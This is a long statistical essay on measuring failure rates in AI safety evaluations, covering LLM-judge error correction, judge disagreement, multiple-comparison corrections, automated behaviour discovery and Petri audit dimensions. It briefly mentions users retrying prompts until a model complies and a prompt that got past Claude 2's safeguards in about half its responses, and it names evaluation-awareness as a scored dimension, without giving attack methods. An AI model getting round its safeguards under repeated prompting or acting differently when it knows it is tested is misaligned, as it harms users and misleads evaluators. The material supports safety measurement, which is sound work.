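Users who keep retrying a prompt until the model complies are a concern. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer in 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs, and in 69% of those 454 pairs a user could expect one within five attempts.

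### Four cases out of 328 prompts

A published result can give exact numbers and still leave the unit unclear. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts held out from training and reported four cases in which a response was more harmful than a fixed refusal used for comparison.

Four of the 328 prompts is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the judging covered 1,640 responses. Dividing four by 1,640 would give 0.24%, with an interval of about 0.07% to 0.62%. That looks much better, but it divides a count of prompts by a count of responses.

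The rate per response matters more for deployment, since users receive responses, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate it. If a prompt counted as a case when any of its five responses was harmful, the four cases could represent anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The card reports that one flagged prompt got past the model's safeguards in about half of its responses, so the failures were not spread evenly over the 1,640 responses.

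Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine gave the correlation within groups. For Claude 2, listing the number of harmful responses to each of the four prompts would have been enough to calculate both rates.

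## Errors from judges and prompt wording

The sample sizes given so far also assume that the judge makes no mistakes. When failures are rare, even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a judge flags 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, and the model's true failure rate is 1%. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are unsafe, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 safe responses. The measured failure rate is therefore 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

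| True failure rate | Correct flags per 10,000 responses | False flags | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 10.8% | 17% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 2.9% | 69% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 199 | 2.4% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 2.1% | 96% |

With this judge, a model that never fails has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 items without a flag. Improvements are also harder to detect. When the true failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.4%, and detecting the change takes about 16,500 items per model, compared with 3,679 for a judge that makes no errors.

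A person can remove the false flags by rereading every flagged response. This takes little work, since the 240-item suite would produce only about seven flags at a true failure rate of 1%. The missed failures remain, because nobody rereads the responses that the judge passed. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 clean items if the judge catches every failure, 332 if it catches 90%, and 427 if it catches 70%.

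### Correcting for known error rates

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work back to the true failure rate. The judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. If it flags a share p of all responses, then

true rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, developed in 1978 for medical screening. For the judge above and a measured rate of 2.88%, it gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88 = 1%.

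In practice, sensitivity and specificity come from a calibration set, a group of responses that both people and the judge have graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty in both. The variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where q₁ is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ unsafe responses, and q₀ is the specificity, measured on m₀ safe ones. Suppose the judge flags 24 of the 240 responses in the running example, and that on a calibration set of 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses it caught 90 and wrongly flagged two. The corrected failure rate is 9.1%. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, its 95% interval runs from 3.1% to 14.5%, about one and a half times as wide as the Wilson interval for the raw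 flags (6.8% to 14.4%).

The interval around the raw score is narrower than the corrected interval but usually worse. In simulations with 1,000 test items, 200 calibration items and a fairly poor judge, Lee and colleagues found that raw-score intervals almost never contained the true value, except at a few particular rates. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The correction is much less useful when failures are rare. If the judge flags only seven of the 240 responses, the corrected rate is 1.0%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Most of that error comes from having only 100 safe responses in the calibration set, so even an unlimited number of test prompts would reduce it only to 1.6 points.

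Correcting a measured rate for a judge's false positives can give a negative result. This happens when the judge flags fewer items than its false-positive rate alone would produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to count similar pairs of reviewer comments, sets the estimate to zero in that case. It put the judge's false-positive rate at 3.2%, based on three errors in 94 pairs, but that result is compatible with any rate from about 0.7% to 9%.

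Using human labels directly may be better than using them to calibrate a judge. Lee and colleagues compared calibrating a judge with having people grade the same number of test responses. If the judge correctly classifies 90% of safe responses and 90% of unsafe ones, calibration gives the smaller variance only when the true failure rate is between 17% and 83%, even with unlimited judge-graded responses. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the lower limit is 2.9%, so at a failure rate of 1% the human grades alone would be more precise.

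### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The judge grades every response, people grade a random subset, and the average difference between their verdicts on that subset estimates the judge's bias:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the other responses − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the subset

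Suppose people grade 60 of the 240 responses and find five failures. The judge flagged all five, plus one safe response, and it also flagged 18 of the other 180. Subtracting its one false flag in 60 from its 10% flag rate gives a corrected failure rate of 8.3%, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The standard error from the 60 human grades alone would be 3.6 points, so adding the judge's verdicts reduces it about as much as grading 39 more responses by hand.

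*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Its variance can still be larger than that of human grades alone, and is about twice as large with the 90%/98% judge and a true rate of 1%. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. The paper also shows that, for pass/fail grades in large samples, no method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight without further assumptions.

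The gain depends on ρ², which here is the squared correlation between the judge's and people's verdicts. If people grade N_lab of N responses, Arawjo gives the equivalent number of human grades as

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human grade worth about one and a half grades, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. But ρ² falls as failures become rarer. The judge that catches 90% of failures and correctly passes 98% of other responses has a ρ² of 0.72 when the model fails 10% of requests, but only 0.27 when it fails 1%. With 60 human grades in a 240-item suite, the effective sample size (N_eff) is 131 in the first case and 76 in the second. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a judge validated on a model with many failures will be as useful on a safer one.

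Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, with an absolute minimum of 15. The evaluator should choose the responses at random and must not have used them to tune the judge. A category with 20 items is smaller than the recommended sample, so people may as well grade all of it. At the price Souly and colleagues paid, grading all 240 responses would cost about $440.

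Small labelled samples also contain few judge errors to learn from. With the 90%/98% judge and a 1% failure rate, a sample of 30 labelled responses will contain no judge errors a little over half the time, and the method then treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented responses to the labelled set, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them.

### Reusing a calibration set

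Labels from an earlier evaluation cost less than new ones, but prediction-powered inference can't safely use them if the failure rate has changed. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity overstates a true failure rate of 10% by 0.8 points and a true rate of 1% by 1.9 points, so the average bias measured at one rate is wrong for the other. Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan–Gladen estimator avoids this problem because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the earlier labels, and these can stay the same when the failure rate changes.

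A judge's error rates may change when the model being evaluated changes. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models had the same true failure rate of 50%, but different judge errors produced measured rates of 46% and 60%. If the evaluator calibrates the judge on the first model and applies the same correction to both, the first model's rate becomes 50%, which is right, but the second's becomes 73%. The correction increases the false difference from 14 points to 23.

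In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that using a shared judge calibration for two models led to a confident conclusion in favour of the less accurate one. The models were answering biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a capability benchmark. Fiedler measures judge quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for those from Qwen 2.5 7B. The correction for judge error divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mismatch between the shared calibration and the judge's actual error rates.

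Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set, which uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. A moderate bias can remain even if the interval for the difference in J includes zero, and this bias matters most when two models are nearly tied.

### False findings from raw judge scores

Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people and then run significance tests on its raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with biased judges and no true difference between the conditions. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers conventionally call a kappa of 0.81 "almost perfect" agreement. For pass/fail scores, judges with that kappa still produced a false-positive rate of about 37% instead of 5%. For ratings on a 1–5 scale, the risk of a false positive was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

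The false-positive rate stayed at 5% when judges were noisy but unbiased, so the inflation comes from bias that affects one condition more than another. A precise judge with a small bias can be worse than a noisy one, because less noise makes the bias easier to mistake for a real difference. The 37% depends on the biases Arawjo simulated, and a different judge with the same kappa could do better or worse.

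Arawjo also tested 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had given the topics almost the same average score, with no significant difference (p = 0.47). The average scores from six language-model judges agreed reasonably well with the human ratings (weighted kappa 0.66) but differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Prediction-powered correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. The corrected test was significant in 5% of 300 repetitions with different random sets of human labels.

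### Disagreement between judges

Results from a single judge also can't show how much they depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this on 36 prompts from AILuminate's public demonstration set, three for each of its 12 hazard categories. Four models answered each prompt, which left 141 responses after three were dropped. Three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) graded every response under five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination, for a total of 50,760 verdicts.

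The analysis uses generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests in the 1970s. The mark on an exam essay, for example, depends on the essay, the marker and the occasion, and some markers are harsh only on certain essays. The theory estimates how much each source, and each combination of sources, contributes to the variance of a single mark. It also predicts how reliable an average mark would be with more essays or more markers. In Messing's version, each prompt with its response is an item and the judge models are the markers.

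Disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for 43.9% of the variance, the largest share. Residual randomness accounted for about 28% and differences between items for about 18%, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges agreed much more closely on the overall rate, because two judges can each flag 6% of responses without flagging the same ones. Messing calculated that using one judge instead of three would increase the variance of the overall rate by 106%.

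Messing then compared two kinds of 95% interval for each of the 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature. The usual interval, based only on variation between items, contained the average over all combinations 80% of the time, while the interval based on the full model contained it 93% of the time. Because this comparison uses that average rather than human verdicts as the reference, it would not reveal a mistake that all three judges share.

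Most of the variance came from a few responses. The judges agreed unanimously on most items, and about 6% (eight or nine responses) were contested. The 141 items came from only 36 prompts, but the model treats them as separate, so its allowance for item sampling is probably too small.

Disagreement between judges can still help find mistakes. In another of Messing's tests, nine people compared how favourably 50 chatbot responses described state institutions in different countries. Language-model judges matched the human majority on every response in the third with the most stable verdicts, but only 55% of the time in the least stable third. An evaluator with little time for human review could start with the responses judges disagree on.

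### Why more items can make coverage worse

In simplified form, with N items, M judges, V wordings and R repeats, the variance of an overall rate is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(item × judge)/(N × M) + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(wording × judge)/(V × M) + σ²(residual)/(N × V × M × R)

Adding items shrinks only the terms that contain N, and repeats shrink only the last term, as with repeated answers to one prompt. An unusual prompt wording, or a judge that is stricter than others on every kind of response, shifts the whole result no matter how many items the suite has.

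Suppose the failure rate averaged over reasonable judges and prompt wordings is 10%, but the chosen judge and wording flag 12% of responses. With 240 items, the normal interval contains 10% about 84% of the time. With 2,400 items, the interval is much narrower and contains 10% only about 15% of the time.

Small components can therefore matter more than their shares suggest. With 141 items, a term that makes up 44% of the variance of one verdict adds only 44%/141, or about 0.3%, of that variance to the variance of the average, while a 1% term that does not shrink as items are added contributes the full 1%. The smaller terms for wording and overall strictness are thus a more likely cause of the low coverage on the safety data than the disagreement about particular items, to which Messing attributes it. That disagreement term shrinks as items are added, and the scatter of a single judge's verdicts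 already includes it.

In a simulation by Messing, the coverage of the usual interval fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Messing took the variances from ratings of political ideology and rescaled them to make the effect of each source of variance easy to see. The simulation therefore illustrates the mechanism, but the 5% figure is not an estimate of coverage in safety evaluations.

The variance shares from the safety data don't carry over to other suites either. With 94% of verdicts safe, disagreement about particular items accounted for about 44% of the variance on the probability scale but 87% on the log-odds scale. This share would change with the failure rate, and it also depends on the judges. On 24 of the items, it was 23.8% with the original three judges, 28.3% with three open-weight models and 60.6% with three newer closed models. With so few items, one or two contested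 responses could account for much of that difference.

The small effect of wording is a lower bound because a language model wrote the alternative instructions, and they may resemble one another more than instructions from different researchers would. Messing also varied only the judge's instructions, so the result does not apply to the wording of the test prompts. When the same judge scores two models using the same instructions, a shift that affects both equally cancels out of the comparison.

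### How many people should rate each item

All these corrections treat the human verdict as correct, but people also disagree with each other. In Messing's test with the nine raters, agreement between individual raters was only moderate (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect), while the average of all nine had a reliability of 0.85.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied how many ratings a comparison between models needs. No public dataset had enough ratings per item, so they fitted a simulator to seven datasets, including one of comments rated for toxicity and one of tweets rated for offensiveness, each with five ratings per item. They simulated human ratings, a model that reproduced the distribution of those ratings and a slightly worse model, and tested whether the difference between the two models was significant.

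Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. When the score was the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean, 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. With a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could work better than spreading them over more items. When the score was the share of items on which one model came closer to the human mean, more items with fewer raters worked better. Extra ratings per item help less with this score because a small change in the averages often doesn't change which model is closer.

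These numbers apply to models that predict human opinion, which are scored differently from a failure rate. If the failure rate is the average of people's pass/fail verdicts, collecting more ratings per item does not reduce the item-sampling error, and neither does collecting repeated answers to each item. Homan and colleagues also treated ratings of different items as independent, but in practice one person usually rates many items. A strict rater then shifts many verdicts at once, and having the same person rate more items does not remove that bias.

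## Testing many dimensions at once

A suite with 12 hazard categories gives an evaluator 12 chances to draw a wrong conclusion. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one in every category, and the evaluator tests each category for a difference at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate, is

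1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Suppose the new model is worse in all 12 categories and each test has 80% power. The probability that all 12 tests detect the problem is 0.8¹² = 7%. For an 80% chance of finding all 12, each test needs about 98% power, which takes roughly twice as many items.

The usual corrections reduce false positives by requiring stronger evidence from each test, so the tests miss more real differences when the number of items stays the same.

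### Four corrections on one set of p-values

Suppose the evaluator compares two models in each of the 12 categories and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Seven of them are below 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00100 | 0.00417 | 0.00417 |
| 2 | 0.00420 | 0.00455 | 0.00833 |
| 3 | 0.00460 | 0.00500 | 0.01250 |
| 4 | 0.01100 | 0.00556 | 0.01667 |
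| 5 | 0.02200 | 0.00625 | 0.02083 |
| 6 | 0.02400 | 0.00714 | 0.02500 |
| 7 | 0.04100 | 0.00833 | 0.02917 |
| 8 to 12 | 0.12 or more | 0.010 to 0.050 | 0.033 to 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a p-value has to be at most 0.05/12 = 0.00417 to count as significant. Only the smallest of the 12 p-values meets this cutoff. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so 12 tests at this cutoff have a family-wise error rate of at most 5%, no matter how the tests are correlated.

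The Šidák correction sets the cutoff that gives 12 independent tests a family-wise error rate of exactly 5%. Solving 1 − (1 − c)¹² = 0.05 gives c = 0.00427, so the second p-value also qualifies. P-values rarely fall in the narrow gap between the two cutoffs, so the two methods nearly always agree.

Holm's method goes down the list and divides 5% by the number of tests still remaining. The first three p-values are below their cutoffs but the fourth is not, so the procedure stops with three rejections. The looser cutoffs are safe because, if k categories have no real difference, all k are still on the list when the first false positive occurs. The cutoff is then at most 0.05/k, which is the Bonferroni cutoff for those k tests. Holm's method finds everything that Bonferroni finds, and sometimes more, with the same guarantee.

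The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings. It counts as findings the largest p-value that is at most its rank times 0.05/12 and all smaller ones. Here the largest is the sixth (0.024, against a cutoff of 0.025), so there are six findings, including the fifth, even though it is above its own cutoff. If i p-values fall below i × 0.05/12, chance alone would put at most 12 × i × 0.05/12 = 0.05i p-values there on average, which is 5% of the i findings. The false discovery rate is guaranteed to be at most 5% when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation.

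Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which the reader can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether language models have coherent preferences, gives the Benjamini–Hochberg version for M tests:

q₍ᵢ₎ = the smallest value of p₍ⱼ₎ × M/j among all ranks j ≥ i

For the fifth p-value this is 0.048, which comes from the sixth. The 5% is an average over many studies, and the share of false findings in a single list can differ greatly from it. If two models are equally safe in every category, the method produces no findings at least 95% of the time, and any it does produce are false.

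Holm's method can give several tests the same adjusted p-value. The second p-value becomes 11 × 0.0042 = 0.0462. The third would become 0.0460, but an adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it, so it also becomes 0.0462. For the same reason, the three non-significant gaps between neighbours in Chandrahas's comparison of nine models all had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 possible pairs, not only the eight pairs of neighbours in the table. The correction has to count every test run, including those left out of the write-up.

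### What a correction costs

With a Bonferroni correction over 12 categories, the exact McNemar test requires nine discordant items in the same direction to reach significance, instead of six, because 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.0078 is above the corrected cutoff and 2 × (1/2)⁹ = 0.0039 is below it. In a 20-item category, that is an observed gap of at least 45 percentage points. The true gap has to be about 52 points for an 80% chance of a significant result, compared with 37 without the correction.

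In larger categories, where the normal approximation works, the correction raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 2.87 standard errors. A test that would have detected a given difference 80% of the time now detects it 47% of the time, and getting back to 80% takes 75% more items.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict when many categories change together. If eight of twelve categories each have six discordant items that all favour the same model, each p-value is 0.031, just below the cutoff of 8 × 0.05/12 = 0.033, and all eight count as findings. With seven such categories, the cutoff is 0.029 and none count. Under Holm's method, none would count in either case.

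Arawjo compared ten correction methods in simulations of 3 to 20 models or prompts answering the same items. Power here is the share of simulations in which the best model differed significantly from every other one.

| Method | False positives, pass/fail items | Power, pass/fail items | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
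| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 45.5% |

The methods that control the family-wise error rate are within about two points of each other in power. Benjamini–Hochberg has more power because it controls the false discovery rate, which is a less strict criterion. Its low false-positive rate in the table is consistent with this, because Arawjo measured false positives with no true differences, and in that situation the two error rates are the same.

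Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method below 30 items and Romano–Wolf for 30 or more. Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by using logical links between hypotheses. If models A and B differ, model C can't be equal to both, so fewer of the remaining hypotheses can be true. Hazard categories don't have these links because a difference on privacy implies nothing about fraud, so Shaffer's method is the same as Holm's for them.

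The Romano–Wolf method resamples the items to estimate how large the biggest of several correlated differences would get by chance. Arawjo advises against it if any model has fewer than five results with the rarer outcome. This will often happen in safety testing, because a model that fails 1% of requests has only two or three failures in 240 items. Holm's method is therefore the sensible default for a small partitioned suite.

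Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix an inaccurate interval method. One of Arawjo's demonstrations compares eight prompts for a small model on 20 support tickets, which makes 28 pairs. With bootstrap intervals and a Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 intervals missed the true difference about 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Bonett–Price intervals with the same correction. But the Bonett–Price intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples with 20 tickets, which rose to 97% with 80 tickets.

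### Which claims need a correction

The claim that every category is below the limit needs no correction for multiple tests if the model passes only when each category passes its own test at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one category is at or above the limit, and that category has at most a 5% chance of passing. Requiring the model to pass the other eleven tests as well cannot raise its overall chance of passing. Roger Berger set out this method, the intersection–union test, in a 1982 article on acceptance sampling, the practice of inspecting a sample of goods before accepting a batch. For a 1% limit, each category needs 299 items without a failure, the same number as if it were the only category.

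By the same reasoning, the highest of the 12 separate 95% upper limits is a valid 95% upper limit on the highest of the 12 true failure rates. If a model has no failures in the running example, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its worst category has a failure rate below 13.9%.

A claim that particular categories are below the limit needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1% in all 12 categories, and the evaluator reports a category as "below 1%" if it has no failures in 299 items. Each category has a 5% chance of being wrongly reported as below 1%, so the chance of at least one such error is 46%.

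Simultaneous bounds solve this. They are 12 separate upper limits that all hold together with 95% confidence. With Bonferroni, the number of clean items per category has to satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05/12

which gives n = 546, or 6,552 items in all. (Šidák saves three items per category.) With 20 clean items in a category, the limit rises from 13.9% to 24.0%.

Simultaneous bounds require more items than the joint claim because they must all hold however the model performs. If a model fails badly on fraud, the bounds for the other 11 categories still hold, whereas the joint test doesn't pass the model and doesn't show which of the other categories are safe. An evaluator who needs only a yes or no for the whole model can use the joint test with 45% fewer items.

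When an evaluator is screening for categories to investigate, a few false alarms are acceptable as long as most of the flagged categories have real problems. Controlling the false discovery rate suits this purpose.

### Letting good models pass

The joint test protects well against unsafe models but rejects many safe ones. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% in every category passes any one 299-item test 74% of the time, but all 12 only 2.8% of the time.

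Allowing a few failures in a larger sample fixes this. Each row below keeps the chance of false certification at 5% or less for a 1% limit.

| Failures allowed per category | Items per category | Total items | Chance that the 0.1% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,588 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 473 | 5,676 | 36% |
| 2 | 628 | 7,536 | 73% |
| 3 | 773 | 9,276 | 91% |

AILuminate's official set has 1,000 prompts per hazard category, which is enough for the last row of the table. Even with that many prompts, a model is likely to pass only if its failure rate is far below the limit. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts in every category has a 46% chance of passing each category and almost no chance of passing all 12.

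The risk of false certification reaches 5% only in the worst case, when one category is exactly at the limit and the others never fail. If two categories are at the limit, the risk falls to about 0.25%. The test is therefore least reliable for a model with a single weak category, which is also the kind of weakness an overall score is most likely to hide.

### Which error matters more

A correction for multiple comparisons can make an evaluation stricter or more lenient, depending on what counts as a false positive. In a certification test, a false positive means passing an unsafe model, so the correction requires more evidence of safety. In a regression test, which checks whether a new model has become worse, a false positive means reporting a decline that didn't happen, so the correction makes real regressions easier to miss.

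Suppose a new model is worse in one category by an amount that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction over 12 categories, the test would detect it less than half the time. A developer who reports "no significant increases after correction" has therefore chosen the method that favors the new model.

Missing a dangerous regression usually does more harm than investigating a false alarm, and retesting removes most false alarms. Suppose the evaluator flags categories at an uncorrected 5%, then retests only the flagged ones, using new items and twice as many per category. With one real regression and 11 unchanged categories, the retests add about 22.5% to the number of items on average. This procedure finds the regression 78% of the time and has about a 3% chance of reporting a false one. A single round with Bonferroni needs 75% more items than the first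 round here for similar power. The evaluator needs a supply of new items for the retests, because reusing the old ones would repeat any bad luck in choosing them.

Some researchers object to routinely correcting for multiple comparisons. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that correction reduces chance findings but causes researchers to miss more real ones, and that it assumes nothing differs from anything else. That assumption is also hard to defend for two language models, which are unlikely to have exactly the same failure rate on any dimension.

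The size of the correction is also somewhat arbitrary. With a Bonferroni correction over AIR-Bench's 314 risks, a difference on any single risk would be significant only if at least 14 of its about 18 items were discordant in the same direction. If the benchmark's designers had grouped the other risks into fewer categories, the threshold for requests about weapons would be lower, even though the evidence about those requests would be the same.

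The objection loses most of its force when someone selects what to report. If a release announcement mentions only the category that improved the most, its p-value of 0.03 means very little, because the smallest of 12 p-values is below 0.05 in 46% of comparisons between equally safe models. An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing the counts for all 12 categories, so that readers can apply their own correction, and by naming any category of special concern before the test. That category can then have its own test at the full 5%. (Hierarchical models, which estimate all the categories together, are another alternative.)

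### When the list of behaviours is open

A suite has a fixed list of dimensions, but some evaluators now use language models to search for behaviours that nobody has listed. The model doing the search proposes a pattern, sends the target model some queries and decides whether the pattern is real. It can propose as many patterns as its budget allows, so false findings accumulate.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, estimated the share of false findings from five search methods that didn't use a statistical test. They tried the methods on harmless behaviours, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English or drawing mostly right-handed people, and then tried to replicate each finding with 100 new queries. The false discovery rate was mostly between 40% and 95%.

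Their first remedy splits the budget in half. The search uses one half to propose patterns, and the other half pays for a proper test of each pattern on new queries. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg called eBH then picks the findings. It replaces p-values with e-values, which measure evidence on a different scale. An e-value is like the money a gambler would have after betting $1 against the null hypothesis at fair odds, so its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. One way to convert a p-value is

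E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses in advance. For K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of α, eBH selects the k largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk).

Unlike the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg method, eBH works however the tests depend on one another, but it requires much stronger evidence. With 12 hypotheses, a target of 10% and κ = 0.5, a single finding needs an e-value of 120, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000017, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg would accept 0.0083. Madras and colleagues used a less demanding, boosted version, which brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target on average but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36%. In a few cases the rate stayed well above the target. It was 29% when the search consisted of asking an image model about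 its own tendency to draw right-handed people, perhaps because some of the proposed patterns were too vague to test consistently.

Part of the lost power comes from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses beforehand. The researchers' method, DISCO, corrects only for the hypotheses that the search actually tests. This would normally risk too many false discoveries, because earlier results influence how many more hypotheses the search tries. DISCO limits that influence by showing the search only a rough category for the evidence on each hypothesis, and by stopping tests of a hypothesis once the evidence is strong or after a set number of rounds. It found about seven true behaviours per run on both text and image tasks, while a similar method with a fixed maximum found just over four. Its estimated false discovery rate was 1% or less.

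A simpler method that tested each hypothesis separately, without controlling the false discovery rate, did nearly as well. It averaged 7.9 true discoveries on the text tasks and 5.9 on the image tasks, and about 1% of its findings were false. But its false discovery rate exceeded the target in a synthetic search where real patterns were rare. Suppose a search tests 100 hypotheses at the 5% level with 80% power. If 50 are true, it will produce about 40 true findings and 2.5 false ones, but if only five are true, it will produce about four true findings and nearly five false ones. A correction is therefore most useful in searches where few hypotheses are likely to be true.

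Even a pattern that replicates on 100 new queries can depend on how the search model wrote them. None of the five tasks involved unsafe behaviour, so the exact error rates may not carry over to safety audits.

### Scoring every item on every dimension

When the dimensions in a suite share items, their tests are correlated, so errors tend to occur together. For 12 tests at the 5% level, the probabilities are as follows.

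| Correlation between tests | At least one false positive, if nothing differs | All 12 detected, if each test has 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 35% |
| 1 | 5% | 80% |

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found a similar effect when comparing models. In simulations with four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, the six pairwise tests produced at least one false positive 19.2% of the time, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests. Most of that reduction comes from each model appearing in three of the six comparisons, so it would also occur if each model answered different questions. A Bonferroni correction lowered the rate to 4.2%.

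Mandujano Reyes then compared six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three just missed significance in a mixed-effects model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033. A single overall test can check whether the models differ at all without a correction for multiple comparisons. On these data, its p-value was 0.0005 when it accounted for the shared questions and 0.013 when it ignored them.

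The auditing tool Petri, which Anthropic has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, has far more dimensions than the running example. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, and in May 2026 Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). According to Meridian Labs, the current version has 38 built-in dimensions and more than 170 seeds, the short instructions that start each scenario. The judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on these dimensions.

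If the 38 dimensions were independent, comparing two equally safe models on all of them at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 86% of the time, and about two on average. The true probability is lower because the dimensions overlap. One of them, "concerning", covers anything concretely concerning or dangerous that the model does, so it is likely to rise whenever a more specific kind of misbehaviour does. Some dimensions don't measure failures. A high score on "admirable" is good, and "eval_awareness" records whether the model knows it is being tested. An evaluator should decide before the run which dimensions count as safety results, since including all 38 makes the correction larger for no benefit.

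Each dimension gets a fairly large sample. If none of 170 transcripts shows a certain behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 1.7%, or 3.8% if the limits must hold for all 38 dimensions at once. These limits assume that every seed gives the model an opportunity to show the behaviour. If only 20 seeds do, the effective sample size for that behaviour is 20. Repeated runs (called epochs in Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*) add transcripts but no new seeds.

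An evaluator can use the correlation between dimensions to get a milder correction than Bonferroni's. To compare two models, the steps are:

1. For each seed, calculate the difference between the models' average scores on every dimension.
2. Choose seeds at random and reverse the sign of all their differences, keeping the dimensions together.
3. Calculate the test statistic for each dimension and record the largest one, ignoring its sign.
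4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the value that the largest statistic exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.

A dimension is significant if its real statistic is above that cutoff. When two dimensions nearly duplicate each other, their statistics reach their largest values together, so the second dimension barely raises the cutoff. The method is less reliable for rare behaviours, where nearly every transcript gets the lowest score and one or two seeds determine the result. In Arawjo's simulations, similar resampling methods performed worst with small samples and very lopsided pass/fail results.

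Scoring the same transcripts on every dimension reduces the number of prompts needed, but it doesn't necessarily make it easier to pass a test that requires zero failures on all dimensions. Suppose a model has a 0.1% failure rate on each of 12 dimensions, and the judge scores 299 shared transcripts on all of them. If failures on different dimensions are independent, the model has a 2.8% chance of passing. That chance rises to 74% only if the same transcripts fail on every dimension.

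## Whether rules relating sample size to the number of features apply

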